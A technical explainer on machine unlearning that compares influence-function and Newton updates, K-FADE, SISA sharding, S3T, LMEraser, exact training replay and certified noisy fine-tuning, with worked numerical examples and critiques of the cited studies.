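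The derivation also assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the two gradients cancel. Developers usually stop training a deep network earlier, to save computation or avoid overfitting, so the gradient on the retained data no longer equals −g_F. A developer could compute the retained gradient directly, but the Newton step would then partly continue the unfinished training as well as remove the forget set.

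Software can avoid storing the Hessian by computing its product with a chosen vector directly from the data. An iterative solver then uses many such products to approximate H⁻¹g, even for a network whose Hessian would not fit in memory. But each product requires a pass through some of the training data, so a system that doesn't store the Hessian has to keep training data instead.

Later work extends Newton-based certificates to some deep networks under additional assumptions. Most practical methods instead change the Hessian or the network so that the update can be computed.

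### Damping, diagonals and linearised networks

Damping replaces H with H + μI, which adds a positive number μ to the curvature in every direction. If μ is large enough, all the curvatures become positive and the matrix has an inverse. In the example with two valleys, μ = 1.2 changes the curvature from −0.73 to 0.47 and moves w from 0.3 to 0.88, close to the valley at 1. But μ = 10 moves w only to 0.33. The result depends on the developer's choice of μ, and no choice indicates which valley retraining would have reached. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the original parameters, so it keeps the updated model closer to the original, whose training data included the forget set.

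A diagonal approximation keeps only each parameter's own curvature, which takes d numbers instead of d², but it ignores how parameters interact. Suppose two parameters each have a curvature of 1, and the Hessian entry that links them is 0.9. For a gradient of (1, 1), the correct step is about 0.53 in each parameter, while the diagonal approximation gives 1, which is almost twice as large. For a gradient of (1, −1), the correct step is 10 in each parameter, in opposite directions, while the diagonal approximation gives 1, which is ten times too small.

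Fisher forgetting, a 2020 method for deep networks by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, uses a diagonal approximation. The Fisher information measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to a change in the weights. It is never negative, so it avoids negative curvature. The method computes the diagonal of the Fisher matrix on the retained data and adds random noise to the weights, with more noise on weights that have less effect on predictions for those data. A weight with one-sixteenth the Fisher information of another gets twice as much noise. The noise destroys information about the forget set, and scaling it this way is meant to preserve performance on everything else. But the method ignores interactions between weights, it still needs the retained data, and its theoretical bound on the remaining information depends on approximations that may not hold for a real network.

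Mixed-privacy forgetting, which Golatkar, Achille and three colleagues proposed later in 2020, changes the network so that the Newton update applies. The developer divides the data into core data, which nobody will ask to delete, and user data, which people may withdraw. An ordinary network trains on the core data. The developer then replaces it with its linear approximation around the trained weights w₀,

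f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)ᵀ(w − w₀),

and fits only the change w − w₀ to the user data with a squared loss. The model can still respond to an image x in complicated ways, but its output is linear in the adjustable weights, so the loss is quadratic. With a penalty on large changes it is also strongly convex, and a Newton step can remove user data.

In exchange, the developer can't delete any of the core data this way. The linear model may also be less accurate than a fully trained network, especially if the user data differ greatly from the core data. And since the Hessian is too large to store, the developer still needs the retained user data to solve for the step.

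### Do influence estimates match retraining?

Researchers can test an influence estimate by deleting an example, retraining the model, and comparing the actual change in its loss on a test example with the predicted change. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) ran this test on networks of increasing size. It measured how closely the predicted ranking of training examples matched the actual one, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and near 0 for a random one.

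A network trained on measurements of iris flowers was small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that adds positive curvature. Without weight decay, the correlation was 0.51, and the Hessian had no inverse until damping was added. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units per layer reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 with a network of 2,600 parameters but 0.22 with the much larger ResNet-50. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15.

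The ImageNet result is hard to interpret because deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million may have too small an effect to measure. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more epochs without deleting anything, the loss on one of their test images fell by 0.679. They also retrained from the existing weights instead of from scratch, to save computation. The two methods gave similar results on a smaller model, but the shortcut could miss cases where retraining from scratch reaches a different minimum.

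Bae and colleagues accept that influence estimates often differ from the results of retraining, but argue that the estimates approximate a different quantity. They identify five sources of the difference.

| Source | How it separates the estimate from retraining |
|---|---|
| Warm start | The estimate describes changes near the trained weights, while retraining from scratch may reach another minimum |
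| Proximity | Damping penalises movement away from the trained weights |
| Non-convergence | Retraining can also improve the fit to other examples if the original training stopped early |
| Linearisation | The estimate extrapolates the effect of a deletion along a straight line |
| Solver error | Iterative solvers only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient |

In image classifiers, small language models and several other kinds of network, the first three sources caused most of the disagreement. The last two, which are errors in the calculation, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. So a better solver would bring influence estimates only slightly closer to the results of retraining.

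Bae and colleagues then define a target that the influence estimates do approximate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. Starting from the trained network, they look for weights that increase the loss on the deleted example while keeping both the weights and the predictions on the training data close to their old values. For a small network on MNIST, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the trained weights, and 0.98 with this target. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81.

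This is a good defence of influence functions for finding mislabelled or unusually important training examples, the uses Bae and colleagues emphasise, but a weaker one for unlearning. The new target is meant to preserve predictions from a model trained on the forget set, so it may also preserve some of what the model learned from that set. A method could match this target perfectly and still produce a model far from a retrained one. Bae and colleagues also found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more examples, so larger deletions make the problem worse.

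### Curvature methods for large models

Researchers have nevertheless applied influence calculations to very large networks. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) lists image models with up to 300 million parameters and language models with up to 52 billion. The language-model work used a form of K-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature by combining two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC stores two million numbers instead of a trillion. It keeps many within-layer interactions that a diagonal approximation loses, but ignores those between layers.

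*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) applies K-FAC to unlearning in language models with 7 billion parameters. Its method, K-FADE, uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that treats the network as locally linear and therefore has no negative curvature. K-FADE computes this matrix on the retained data and takes one or more steps that increase the loss on the forget set. Including the forget set in the matrix generally caused more unwanted changes elsewhere. This fits the earlier regression example, where the correct curvature came from the retained points alone.

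K-FADE was tested on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about fictitious authors and then has to unlearn some of them. The main score measures how closely the unlearned model matches a retrained one. It is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the two models' answers, so a value near 1 means the test found almost no difference. When the forget set contained 10% of the authors, K-FADE scored 0.85, while SOUL, a method that uses a diagonal Hessian, scored less than one trillionth.

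But in other tests, the unlearned model was not equivalent to a retrained one. On questions about the retained authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.52 for K-FADE and 0.98 for the retrained model. When asked about the genre of a deleted author, the retrained model gave a fluent but wrong answer, while K-FADE's model repeated fragments of her name. McKinney and colleagues give no formal guarantee, and say that the errors from linearising the network and assuming that training had converged are generally unknown.

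The update can also require a lot of computation. In a test on a smaller language model, fitting the most detailed version of K-FAC took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. Simpler versions and smaller samples of the retained data were faster, and saving the fitted matrix reduces the computation for later requests. Repeating the original pretraining would take far more computation than repeating the fine-tuning, so the method may save more when the forget set comes from pretraining. However, McKinney and colleagues mainly used fine-tuning data to test how closely the method matches retraining, so the quality of the result is less clear for pretraining data.

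K-FADE can also suppress knowledge when the training examples it came from are unknown. On multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, it reduced a model's accuracy from 64% to 30%, where guessing would give about 25%. After 200 steps of further training on related documents, nearly all the lost accuracy returned. A model that had never learned the material would be unlikely to learn it so quickly, so the update had probably made the knowledge harder to use without removing it from the weights.

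To handle many requests faster, Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, compute a damped influence update for one example and reuse it, after rescaling, for similar examples. They report that this is 82 times as fast as standard influence unlearning. The method assumes that examples with strongly correlated features have nearly proportional gradients, but gradients also depend on labels. In logistic regression, two examples with identical features and opposite labels have gradients that point in opposite directions, so reusing one example's update for the other would move the model the wrong way.

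## How far can partial retraining make exact unlearning affordable for deep networks?

After ordinary training, exact unlearning for a deep network generally requires repeating every training step from the deleted record's first use onward. Partial retraining reduces this work by organising training in advance so that each record can affect only one part of the model or only the later part of the run.

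### Shards, slices and votes

Bourtoule and colleagues call their method SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer randomly divides the training data into shards, with each record in exactly one shard, and trains a separate copy of the network on each shard. The copies never exchange gradients or parameters, so a record can influence only one of them.

The developer also divides each shard into slices. Each shard's network trains on slice 1, then slices 1 and 2, then slices 1 to 3, and so on, and the developer saves a checkpoint after every stage. At prediction time, all the networks process the input and the system returns the label with the most votes. The voting rule should not learn from the training data, because it might then need retraining too. Bourtoule and colleagues considered a model that learns how much weight to give each network's vote,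 but found that the small gain in accuracy did not justify the extra work.

Suppose someone asks to delete a record in slice 3 of a shard. The developer loads the checkpoint from the end of stage 2, which never used the record, and repeats the later stages without it. The networks for the other shards stay the same. The result has the same distribution as SISA training from scratch on the retained data, so the unlearning is exact. However, it is exact relative to a retrained SISA system, not to a single network retrained on all the retained data.

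Slicing saves less work than sharding because the later stages use more data. With four slices and the same number of passes in each stage, the stages take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of work, or 10 in total. Deleting a record from slice 1, 2, 3 or 4 means repeating 10, 9, 7 or 4 units, which is 7.5 on average. With R slices, the average share of the work repeated is 2/3 + 1/(3R), so even with many slices, a single deletion is at most 1.5 times as fast. Sharding doesn't have this limit, and with 20 shards, a single deletion affects only a twentieth of the data.

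The developer has to store all the retained data, a record of where each example is, and a checkpoint for every slice of every shard. Twenty shards of 50 slices each need 1,000 checkpoints. For ResNet-50, which has about 25.6 million parameters, the checkpoints take up about 100 gigabytes. For a language model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, they take up 14 terabytes. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that disk space is cheap compared with renting processors for retraining. At the lowest storage price they quote, 14 terabytes would cost about $320 a month.

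Prediction also takes more computation because all 20 networks have to process every input, even if no one asks for a deletion.

### How many shards do the deletions hit?

If K deletion requests fall at random on S shards, each shard escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K).

For 20 shards, this is 20(1 − 0.95^K).

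| Requests in one batch | Shards hit, on average | Share of the data to retrain on | Speed-up from sharding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 20× |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% | 4.4× |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% | 1.6× |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% | 1.05× |

Bourtoule and colleagues similarly found a speed-up only when there are fewer than about three requests per shard. With an average of three requests per shard, the formula gives a shard only about an e⁻³, or 5%, chance of needing no retraining, however many shards there are.

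The table assumes that the developer collects requests and processes them together. Processing 60 requests one at a time would take about 5% of a full training each, or three full trainings in total, before any saving from slicing. Retraining an ordinary network after each request would take 60 full trainings. But if the developer can wait for all 60 requests, one ordinary retraining handles them all, and SISA saves almost nothing. SISA is therefore most useful to a developer who must act on each request quickly.

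The published speed-ups follow the same pattern. All three of these experiments used 20 shards of 50 slices.

| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (customers' shopping records) | 8 | 4.63× | Under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45× | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 points (top-5) |

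Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The small speed-up on ImageNet is due more to the number of requests than to the difficulty of the task. Requests made up about 0.003% of the dataset in each experiment, so ImageNet, the largest dataset, had the most. Sharding alone should give speed-ups of about 3.0× for 8 requests, 1.7× for 18 and 1.2× for 39, and slicing should add some more. Bourtoule and colleagues found a speed-up of 8.01× on a smaller version of ImageNet with only four requests.

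Three requests per shard may be enough in practice. Bourtoule and colleagues cite work from Google suggesting that there is roughly one right-to-be-forgotten request per million records. At that rate, a shard could hold up to about three million records before the advantage disappeared. However, the estimate would not cover a sudden large request, such as a court order to remove a publisher's entire archive, which would probably have records in every shard.

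A developer who can predict which users are likely to request deletion can reduce retraining by grouping their data instead of sharding at random. Suppose 10% of users are much more likely than the rest to ask for deletion. Random sharding puts some of them in every shard, while grouping them together leaves most shards untouched. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this for SVHN with three imaginary countries whose residents had different probabilities of requesting deletion. Grouping reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%, partly because the shards had unequal sizes. They also warn that grouping could make predictions less fair, since people whom a model treats badly may be more likely to withdraw their data.

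The same idea can help delete a whole category. Random sharding spreads a category across all the shards, so removing it requires retraining everything. Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, instead assign each category to a single shard. But a network that trains on new categories in each slice tends to forget the earlier ones, so they mix 30% of the earlier data into each later stage. With two shards of five slices, the system reached 73.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

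### Why not use more shards?

More shards would allow more requests, but each network would have less data to learn from. ImageNet has about 1,280 photographs per category, so with 20 shards, each network trains on about 64 per category. To keep 1,000 requests below an average of three per shard, a developer would need at least 334 shards, which would leave each network about four photographs per category.

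Voting recovers only part of the lost accuracy. On Purchase, SVHN and MNIST, Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 5 points when they used more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, majority voting lost an average of 16.14 points of top-5 accuracy across their experiments. Averaging the networks' predicted probabilities reduced the loss to 11.77 points, since averaging also takes into account each network's second and third choices.

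They also compared SISA with training one network on one shard and discarding the rest of the data. This takes even less retraining, because most deletion requests concern records the network never used. But it was less accurate than SISA, so the other networks' votes do improve accuracy.

Transfer learning reduces the accuracy loss much further. The developer starts every network from a model that has learned general visual features from public data, so each network only has to learn the new task from its shard. Bourtoule and colleagues trained the starting model on ImageNet and used CIFAR-100 as the new task. With ten shards, SISA lost about 4 points of top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first prediction, and less than 1 point of top-5 accuracy. They summarise the remaining loss on complex tasks as about 2 points.

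In the transfer experiment, accuracy improved because most of the learning came from data that the developer did not expect to delete. That data was the ImageNet photographs used to train the shared starting model, so deleting one of them would mean retraining that model and everything built on it. Transfer learning therefore does not solve the 19-point accuracy loss on ImageNet itself.

### Confining deletable data to small parts of a large model

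Later methods extend this division by starting with a large pretrained model, keeping its weights fixed, and letting the deletable data affect only a small addition to it. Retraining the addition takes far less computation than retraining the model.

#### Switching off layers

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, describe a method called S3T. It uses LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix:

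W = W₀ + XᵀY.

Training adjusts only X and Y and keeps the pretrained matrix W₀ fixed. If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000 and X and Y have 8 rows each, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

Like SISA, S3T divides the data into shards and slices. In each shard, stage 1 trains the additions to the network's last layer on slice 1. Stage 2 freezes these and trains the additions to the second-last layer on slices 1 and 2, and later stages continue in this way through the network. Only the additions from stage 3 onwards can depend on slice 3, so the developer can delete a record from slice 3 by setting those additions to zero. This takes no training data and almost no computation.

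A deletion from slice 1 would switch off everything, so the developer trains several versions in advance with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders might be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the 2-3-4-1 version still has usable additions from slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next request concerns slice 2, the 3-4-1-2 version still has usable additions from slices 3 and 4. The developer retrains only when no usable versions remain.

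Extra slice orders let the system handle more deletion requests before it fails. Suppose there are five shards of four slices each, requests fall on random slices, and the developer falls back on saved checkpoints without retraining. With SISA's single order per shard, the system fails once requests have hit the first slice of all five shards, which takes 46 requests on average. With four orders that each start with a different slice, it fails once requests have hit all 20 slices, which takes 72 on average. In an experiment with this layout, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that SISA failed after about 40 requests. Using more orders than slices does not delay failure further, but it raises the chance that a version with more usable slices survives.

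Over 1,000 deletion requests on CIFAR-10, S3T's total deletion time was 2.8 times lower than SISA's and 25 times lower than that of retraining after every request. Training slice by slice did little harm to the model's performance before any deletions. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters trained this way scored 51.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, training with four different slice orders takes about four times as much computation before the first deletion.

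Switching off layers also does not quite meet the definition of exact unlearning used here. The remaining model never used the deleted record, but it has lost what it learned from the other records in that slice, which a model retrained on the retained data would have used. S3T therefore removes the record's influence completely but does not reproduce the retrained model, and its accuracy falls as deletion requests accumulate until the developer fully retrains the additions. The same is true of SISA if the developer returns to an old checkpoint and does not repeat the later stages.

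#### One prompt per cluster

*LMEraser* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses an even smaller addition. It starts with an image model trained on public data and groups the private images into clusters of similar ones. For each cluster, it trains a classifier and a prompt, which is a learned pattern of pixel values that the system adds to the border of every image. A new image gets the prompt and classifier of the nearest cluster. Deleting a private image requires retraining only its own cluster's prompt and classifier.

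Clustering could itself cause a problem, because deleting one image might move others to different clusters. Xu and colleagues cluster a random sample and assign each remaining image to the nearest cluster. An image outside the sample doesn't affect where the others go, so the developer has to repeat the clustering only when someone deletes a sampled image.

On CIFAR-100, LMEraser took an average of 12 seconds to process a deletion, while Xu and colleagues list full retraining and SISA as taking days. But those two methods also retrained the large public model, which LMEraser keeps fixed. A fairer comparison is with training a single prompt on all the private data while keeping the same model fixed. That took 4,048 seconds, about 325 times as long as LMEraser, which used 347 clusters for this dataset. On SVHN, with only 30 clusters, LMEraser was about 22 times as fast as a single prompt.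 The speed-up roughly follows the number of clusters, as it would with shards, and using more clusters reduced accuracy, as using more shards does.

The method assumes that nobody will ask to delete public data, and Xu and colleagues give ImageNet and Wikipedia as examples. This is a strong assumption, because photographs and encyclopaedia articles often show or describe real people.

#### Examples in the prompt

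A language model can also learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Deleting a training example that is not in the prompt may still require work, because that example may have influenced which ones the developer chose to include.

If the examples in the prompt were chosen at random, the developer only has to draw a replacement when one of them is deleted. More careful selection often gives better results. One method clusters all the available examples and picks the one nearest to the centre of each cluster, so any deletion could change the centres and the selection. In *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024) replace the clustering step with the rounded k-means method of Ginart and colleagues, which usually leaves the centres unchanged after a deletion. With n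 examples, the chance that the centres change is proportional to 1/n, and redoing the clustering takes work proportional to n, so the expected work per deletion does not grow with the dataset. It also doesn't depend on the size of the language model.

The examples make the prompt longer, however, so every query takes more computation. On a task about sports, fine-tuning a Llama model and then deleting one example took 71 trillion arithmetic operations on average. Each query to the fine-tuned model took 7 billion operations, compared with 20.7 billion for a prompt with two examples. At a difference of 13.7 billion operations per query, in-context learning takes less computation overall only if the model answers fewer than about 5,200 queries per deletion request. With four examples in the prompt, the threshold falls to about 2,600.

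Muresanu and colleagues make the same calculation for SISA with four shards, where all four networks must process each query, and get about 2,700. A popular service may answer millions of queries for every deletion request, in which case ordinary fine-tuning with occasional retraining would take less computation than either alternative. In-context learning matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on several of the 15 tasks but did worse on others, and Muresanu and colleagues could not explain the difference.

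#### The pretraining data

None of these methods helps delete the data used to pretrain the model. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state this limit as an assumption, and the 2025 version of the in-context work, *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, limits its result to data used to adapt a pretrained model. This may be enough for a company that adapts a public model to its own customers' records, but it leaves out most of the training data that the public model's developer used. If a customer's review is in the fine-tuning data and also on a web page in the pretraining data, removing it from the fine-tuning data does not remove its influence from the model.

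### Replaying the original run

Another approach keeps a single ordinary network and repeats its training from just before the first use of the deleted data. This replay recomputes the later gradients instead of subtracting old updates, which gave the wrong answer in the two-step regression example. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows how to do this with a result that is exact to the last bit.

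Before training, the developer writes a plan that lists each small batch's examples, random seed, learning rate (the step size at that point) and the update it contributes to. During training, the computer logs what it did and saves occasional checkpoints of the weights and the optimiser's state. The optimiser turns gradients into updates, and common optimisers keep running averages of past gradients. The checkpoints need these averages because two models with the same weights but different averages would develop differently under further training.

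When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the first update that used any of the records and loads the latest checkpoint before it. The computer follows the original plan from there, replacing each deleted record with a placeholder whose loss has zero weight. The placeholder contributes nothing to the gradient but keeps the batch the same size. Without it, the computer might use different random numbers, or add the remaining terms in a different order and get slightly different results because of rounding.

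Two further rules keep the retained examples' contributions unchanged. The loss is a sum over examples, because with an average, removing one example from a batch of four would increase each remaining example's share from 1/4 to 1/3. Training also skips any update that would have used only deleted records, because the optimiser's running averages could change the model's weights even with a gradient of zero.

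Abdullah X compared each replayed model with a separate run that followed the same plan and blanked out the same records. For a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters, every parameter and the optimiser's state matched exactly after a random 5% of the records were deleted. The results also matched exactly for a 160-million-parameter model under four different patterns of deletion, and for a Llama model with about a billion parameters after 400 of 4,000 examples were deleted. The replay did not need the deleted text, which had been removed from its dataset.

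These experiments show that the computation is repeatable at this scale. However, the two runs shared most of their code, so an error in it could have affected both. Each run used one graphics processor and continued training an existing model. Exact replay would be harder for pretraining a large model, which uses many processors at once.

### Why scattered deletions defeat replay

For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the log and the list of examples took up only about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. The main burden is computation, because replay has to start from a point in training before the earliest deleted record.

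Suppose training makes one pass through T records in random order, and m of them need deleting. The m records divide the others into m + 1 gaps, which have the same average length. The first deleted record is therefore on average at position

(T + 1)/(m + 1).

For a single deletion, this point is about halfway through the run. For 200 deletions, it is about 1/201, or 0.5%, of the way through, so the developer has to replay about 99.5% of the run even with a checkpoint at exactly that point.

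| Random deletions | Average share of the run to replay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 200 | 99.5% |
| 1,013 | 99.9% |

The last row matches the test on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which deleted 1,013 of 20,256 records. The first deleted record affected one of the earliest updates, and the only earlier checkpoint was from the start of the run. Replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

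Training with several passes makes this worse, because every record appears in the first pass. With five passes, even a single deleted record first appears on average 10% of the way through the run, so 90% of the run must be replayed.

Replay saves much more work when the deleted records are all near the end. In one test on the smaller Pythia model, Abdullah X deleted records from late in the run, so replay could start from a checkpoint with 41% of the updates left to repeat. A developer could plan for this by training last on the data that people are most likely to withdraw. SISA needs less work for a single random deletion, since 20 shards reduce it to 5%, compared with 50% for replay. But replay keeps one network, so it avoids both the loss of accuracy from small shards and the need to run 20 networks for each prediction.

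### Two exact targets

A replayed model can differ from one that the developer retrains in the ordinary way, even though both are exact and neither has used the deleted example. The regression example shows this if the step size is 0.1 for the first update and 0.05 for the second. The original run starts at w = 0 and trains on (3,7), then on (1,2). To delete (3,7), replay skips the first update and trains on (1,2) with the second update's step size of 0.05. The slope at w = 0 is −2, so w becomes 0.1. Ordinary retraining uses (1,2) in the first update, with a step size of 0.1, so w becomes 0.2.

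The same thing happens in larger networks. When records are removed, ordinary retraining fills the gaps in the batches with the records that come next. This changes which examples train together and can reduce the number of updates. Abdullah X found that retraining with refilled batches gave different weights from replay in all four tests on the 160-million-parameter model. Removing the records without inserting placeholders also gave different weights.

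Which target is better depends on the purpose. Ordinary retraining gives the model the developer would have built without the data, while replay gives the model this particular run would have produced with the data blanked out. Replay has only one correct result, so another engineer with the log, checkpoint and retained data can repeat the computation and compare the files. An outsider cannot verify from the weights alone that a deletion took place. The replayed model does not depend on what the deleted records contained, but it still depends on their positions in the plan, because the blanks leave some batches with fewer examples.

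### What the developer has to decide in advance

All these methods need preparation before the deletable data enter training.

| Method | Preparation | What the developer keeps for later deletions |
|---|---|---|
| SISA | Separate networks for each shard, with a checkpoint for every slice | The retained data and all checkpoints |
| S3T | Additions trained slice by slice, in several orders | The additions, and the retained data for the next retraining |
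| LMEraser | A fixed public model, with a prompt and classifier for each cluster | The retained private data, by cluster |
| In-context learning | A fixed language model and rounded clustering of the examples | The retained examples and saved clustering results |
| Replay | A complete plan, a repeatable computation and checkpoints | The retained data, the log and the checkpoints |

A developer who has already trained an ordinary network on the data cannot add these protections afterwards. There is no checkpoint from before a record's first use, unless someone happened to save one, and the record could have influenced any part of the network. The developer would have to retrain everything once under the new arrangement, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.

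The need for retained data is almost as strict. S3T can delete records without any data by switching off additions, and a SISA developer can do so by returning to an old checkpoint. Both methods also discard what the model learned from other people's records, and both eventually run out of usable versions. Restoring that knowledge, or matching a retrained model exactly, requires training on the retained data again.

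## Can a deep network get a formal guarantee without being retrained?

A deep network can get an (ε, δ)-unlearning certificate without being retrained from scratch. One method from 2025 provides it without assuming anything about the loss, but adds random noise to every weight. Further training can then repair a small network, although in one with millions of weights the noise may overwhelm everything the model has learned.

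### The first certificates for non-convex losses

Certificates for convex losses rely on the loss having a single minimum. When the loss has more than one, a proof can instead bound how far apart two runs end up, one starting from the original model and the other from a model trained without the forget set.

A formal guarantee without retraining usually requires a smooth loss. A loss is smooth with constant L if the gradients at two points a distance r apart differ by at most Lr. A gradient step with step size γ then multiplies the distance between two training runs by at most 1 + γL. With γ = 0.01 and L = 10, the distance can grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, or about 14,000 over 100 steps.

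Two methods from 2024 depend on knowing L. In Langevin unlearning, by Chien and colleagues, the developer adds noise at every training step and, after a deletion request, continues the noisy training on the retained data. In Rewind-to-Delete, by Mu and Klabjan, the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint, which depends less on the deleted records, and resumes training on the retained data. Koloskova and colleagues list L among the constants that nobody can compute for a real network, and networks with abrupt changes in slope, such as those using the common ReLU function, are not smooth. Rewind-to-Delete also needs noise that grows exponentially with L. Langevin unlearning needs a further condition on the distribution that noisy training settles into, which in practice limits it mainly to models like logistic regression.

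Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, adapt the Newton update instead. They keep the weights within a distance C of zero during training, and add damping λ to the Hessian. If M limits how fast the curvature changes, the distance between the updated model and the retrained one is at most

2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min).

λ_min is the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, the curvature in the direction where the loss curves downwards most. The developer needs a bound on λ_min to know how much noise to add, but this bound is hard to find for a large network.

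The bound is also very loose. Two models that both lie within C of zero are never more than 2C apart, so the original model is within 2C of the retrained one before any update. When λ_min is negative, as is normal for a deep network, the formula always gives more than 2C. The Newton step may bring the model closer to the retrained one, but the proof doesn't show this. In a test on a convolutional network, the bound fell from about 35,000 without added damping to 44 with the heaviest damping, while the actual distance stayed near 26.

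Hiding a distance of 44 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 210 to each weight, which would destroy the network. Yet test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.0% both before and after unlearning. Zhang and colleagues treat M and L as adjustable settings, acknowledge that this makes the stated certification level imprecise, and say that an ε below 1 is sometimes hard to achieve for deep networks. Their results on networks up to ResNet-18 are therefore better evidence for a fast approximate method than for a strong certificate. The method was more than ten times as fast as retraining and used samples of the retained data to estimate the Hessian.

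### Noisy fine-tuning

The method of Koloskova and colleagues replaces the smoothness condition with clipping, which shortens a list of numbers to a maximum length while keeping its direction. The length is the square root of the sum of the squares. The developer clips the original model to length C₀ and then repeats a noisy training step T times:

w_{t+1} = w_t − γ · clip(g_t, C₁) + noise.

Here g_t is the gradient on a batch of retained data, clipped to length C₁, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each weight. The method then fine-tunes the model on the retained data without clipping or noise. This step can't weaken the certificate, because it uses no information about the forget set except what is already in the noisy model.

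The result satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if

σ² = 9 log(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

The proof compares this run with an imaginary run of the same procedure that starts from a retrained model. After clipping, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Each clipped gradient has length at most C₁, so one step can push the runs apart by at most 2γC₁, whatever the shape of the loss. Over T steps, the noise therefore has to mask a total gap of up to 2(C₀ + C₁γT).

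The factor of T in the denominator comes from dividing the gap among the steps. Hiding a gap of length a with Gaussian noise causes a privacy loss proportional to a²/σ². If each of the T steps hides an equal part of the gap, the loss per step is proportional to 1/T², so the total loss is proportional to 1/T.

More steps reduce the noise needed per step, but they also let the clipped gradients push the runs further apart. The best number of steps is T = C₀/(γC₁), at which the two terms in the brackets are equal. For example, with C₀ = C₁ = 1 and γ = 0.0001, the best number is 10,000. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, 10,000 steps require σ of about 0.20, while either 2,500 or 40,000 steps would require about 0.25.

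### The cost of having many weights

As with the noisy Newton update, the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. With a σ of 0.20 and ten million weights, the noise added in one step has a length of about 640, while the clipped model has a length of at most 1.

The noise also accumulates. Because it is independent at each step, its total length grows with the square root of the number of steps and reaches about 64,000 after 10,000 steps. The clipped gradient steps can't correct this, since together they move the model by at most C₁γT = 1. A simpler method called output perturbation, which adds all the noise at once, would require a σ of about 9.7 and give a total length of about 31,000. Spreading the noise over many steps therefore makes each disturbance smaller but roughly doubles the total in this example.

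Output perturbation needs no data to produce its certificate, because it only clips the model and adds noise. A developer who has lost the whole training set could still certify a model this way, but the model would probably be useless. Noisy fine-tuning therefore needs the retained data mainly to make the model accurate again.

### Results on small networks

Koloskova and colleagues reduce the noise in two ways. First, they calculate the privacy loss more exactly using Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In the example above, this lowers σ from 0.20 to about 0.16, but the noise would still overwhelm a large network. Second, they add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights towards zero at each step. This brings the two runs closer together and reduces the noise left from earlier steps, but also erases more of the original model.

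The networks were small, with about 4,000 weights for MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random 10% of the data, and the target was ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table shows how many passes through the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation, then fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning with clipped gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
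| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The saving was 44% at 40% accuracy but only 23% at 50% accuracy. Both accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, on which the convolutional network in the Newton experiments reached 83%.

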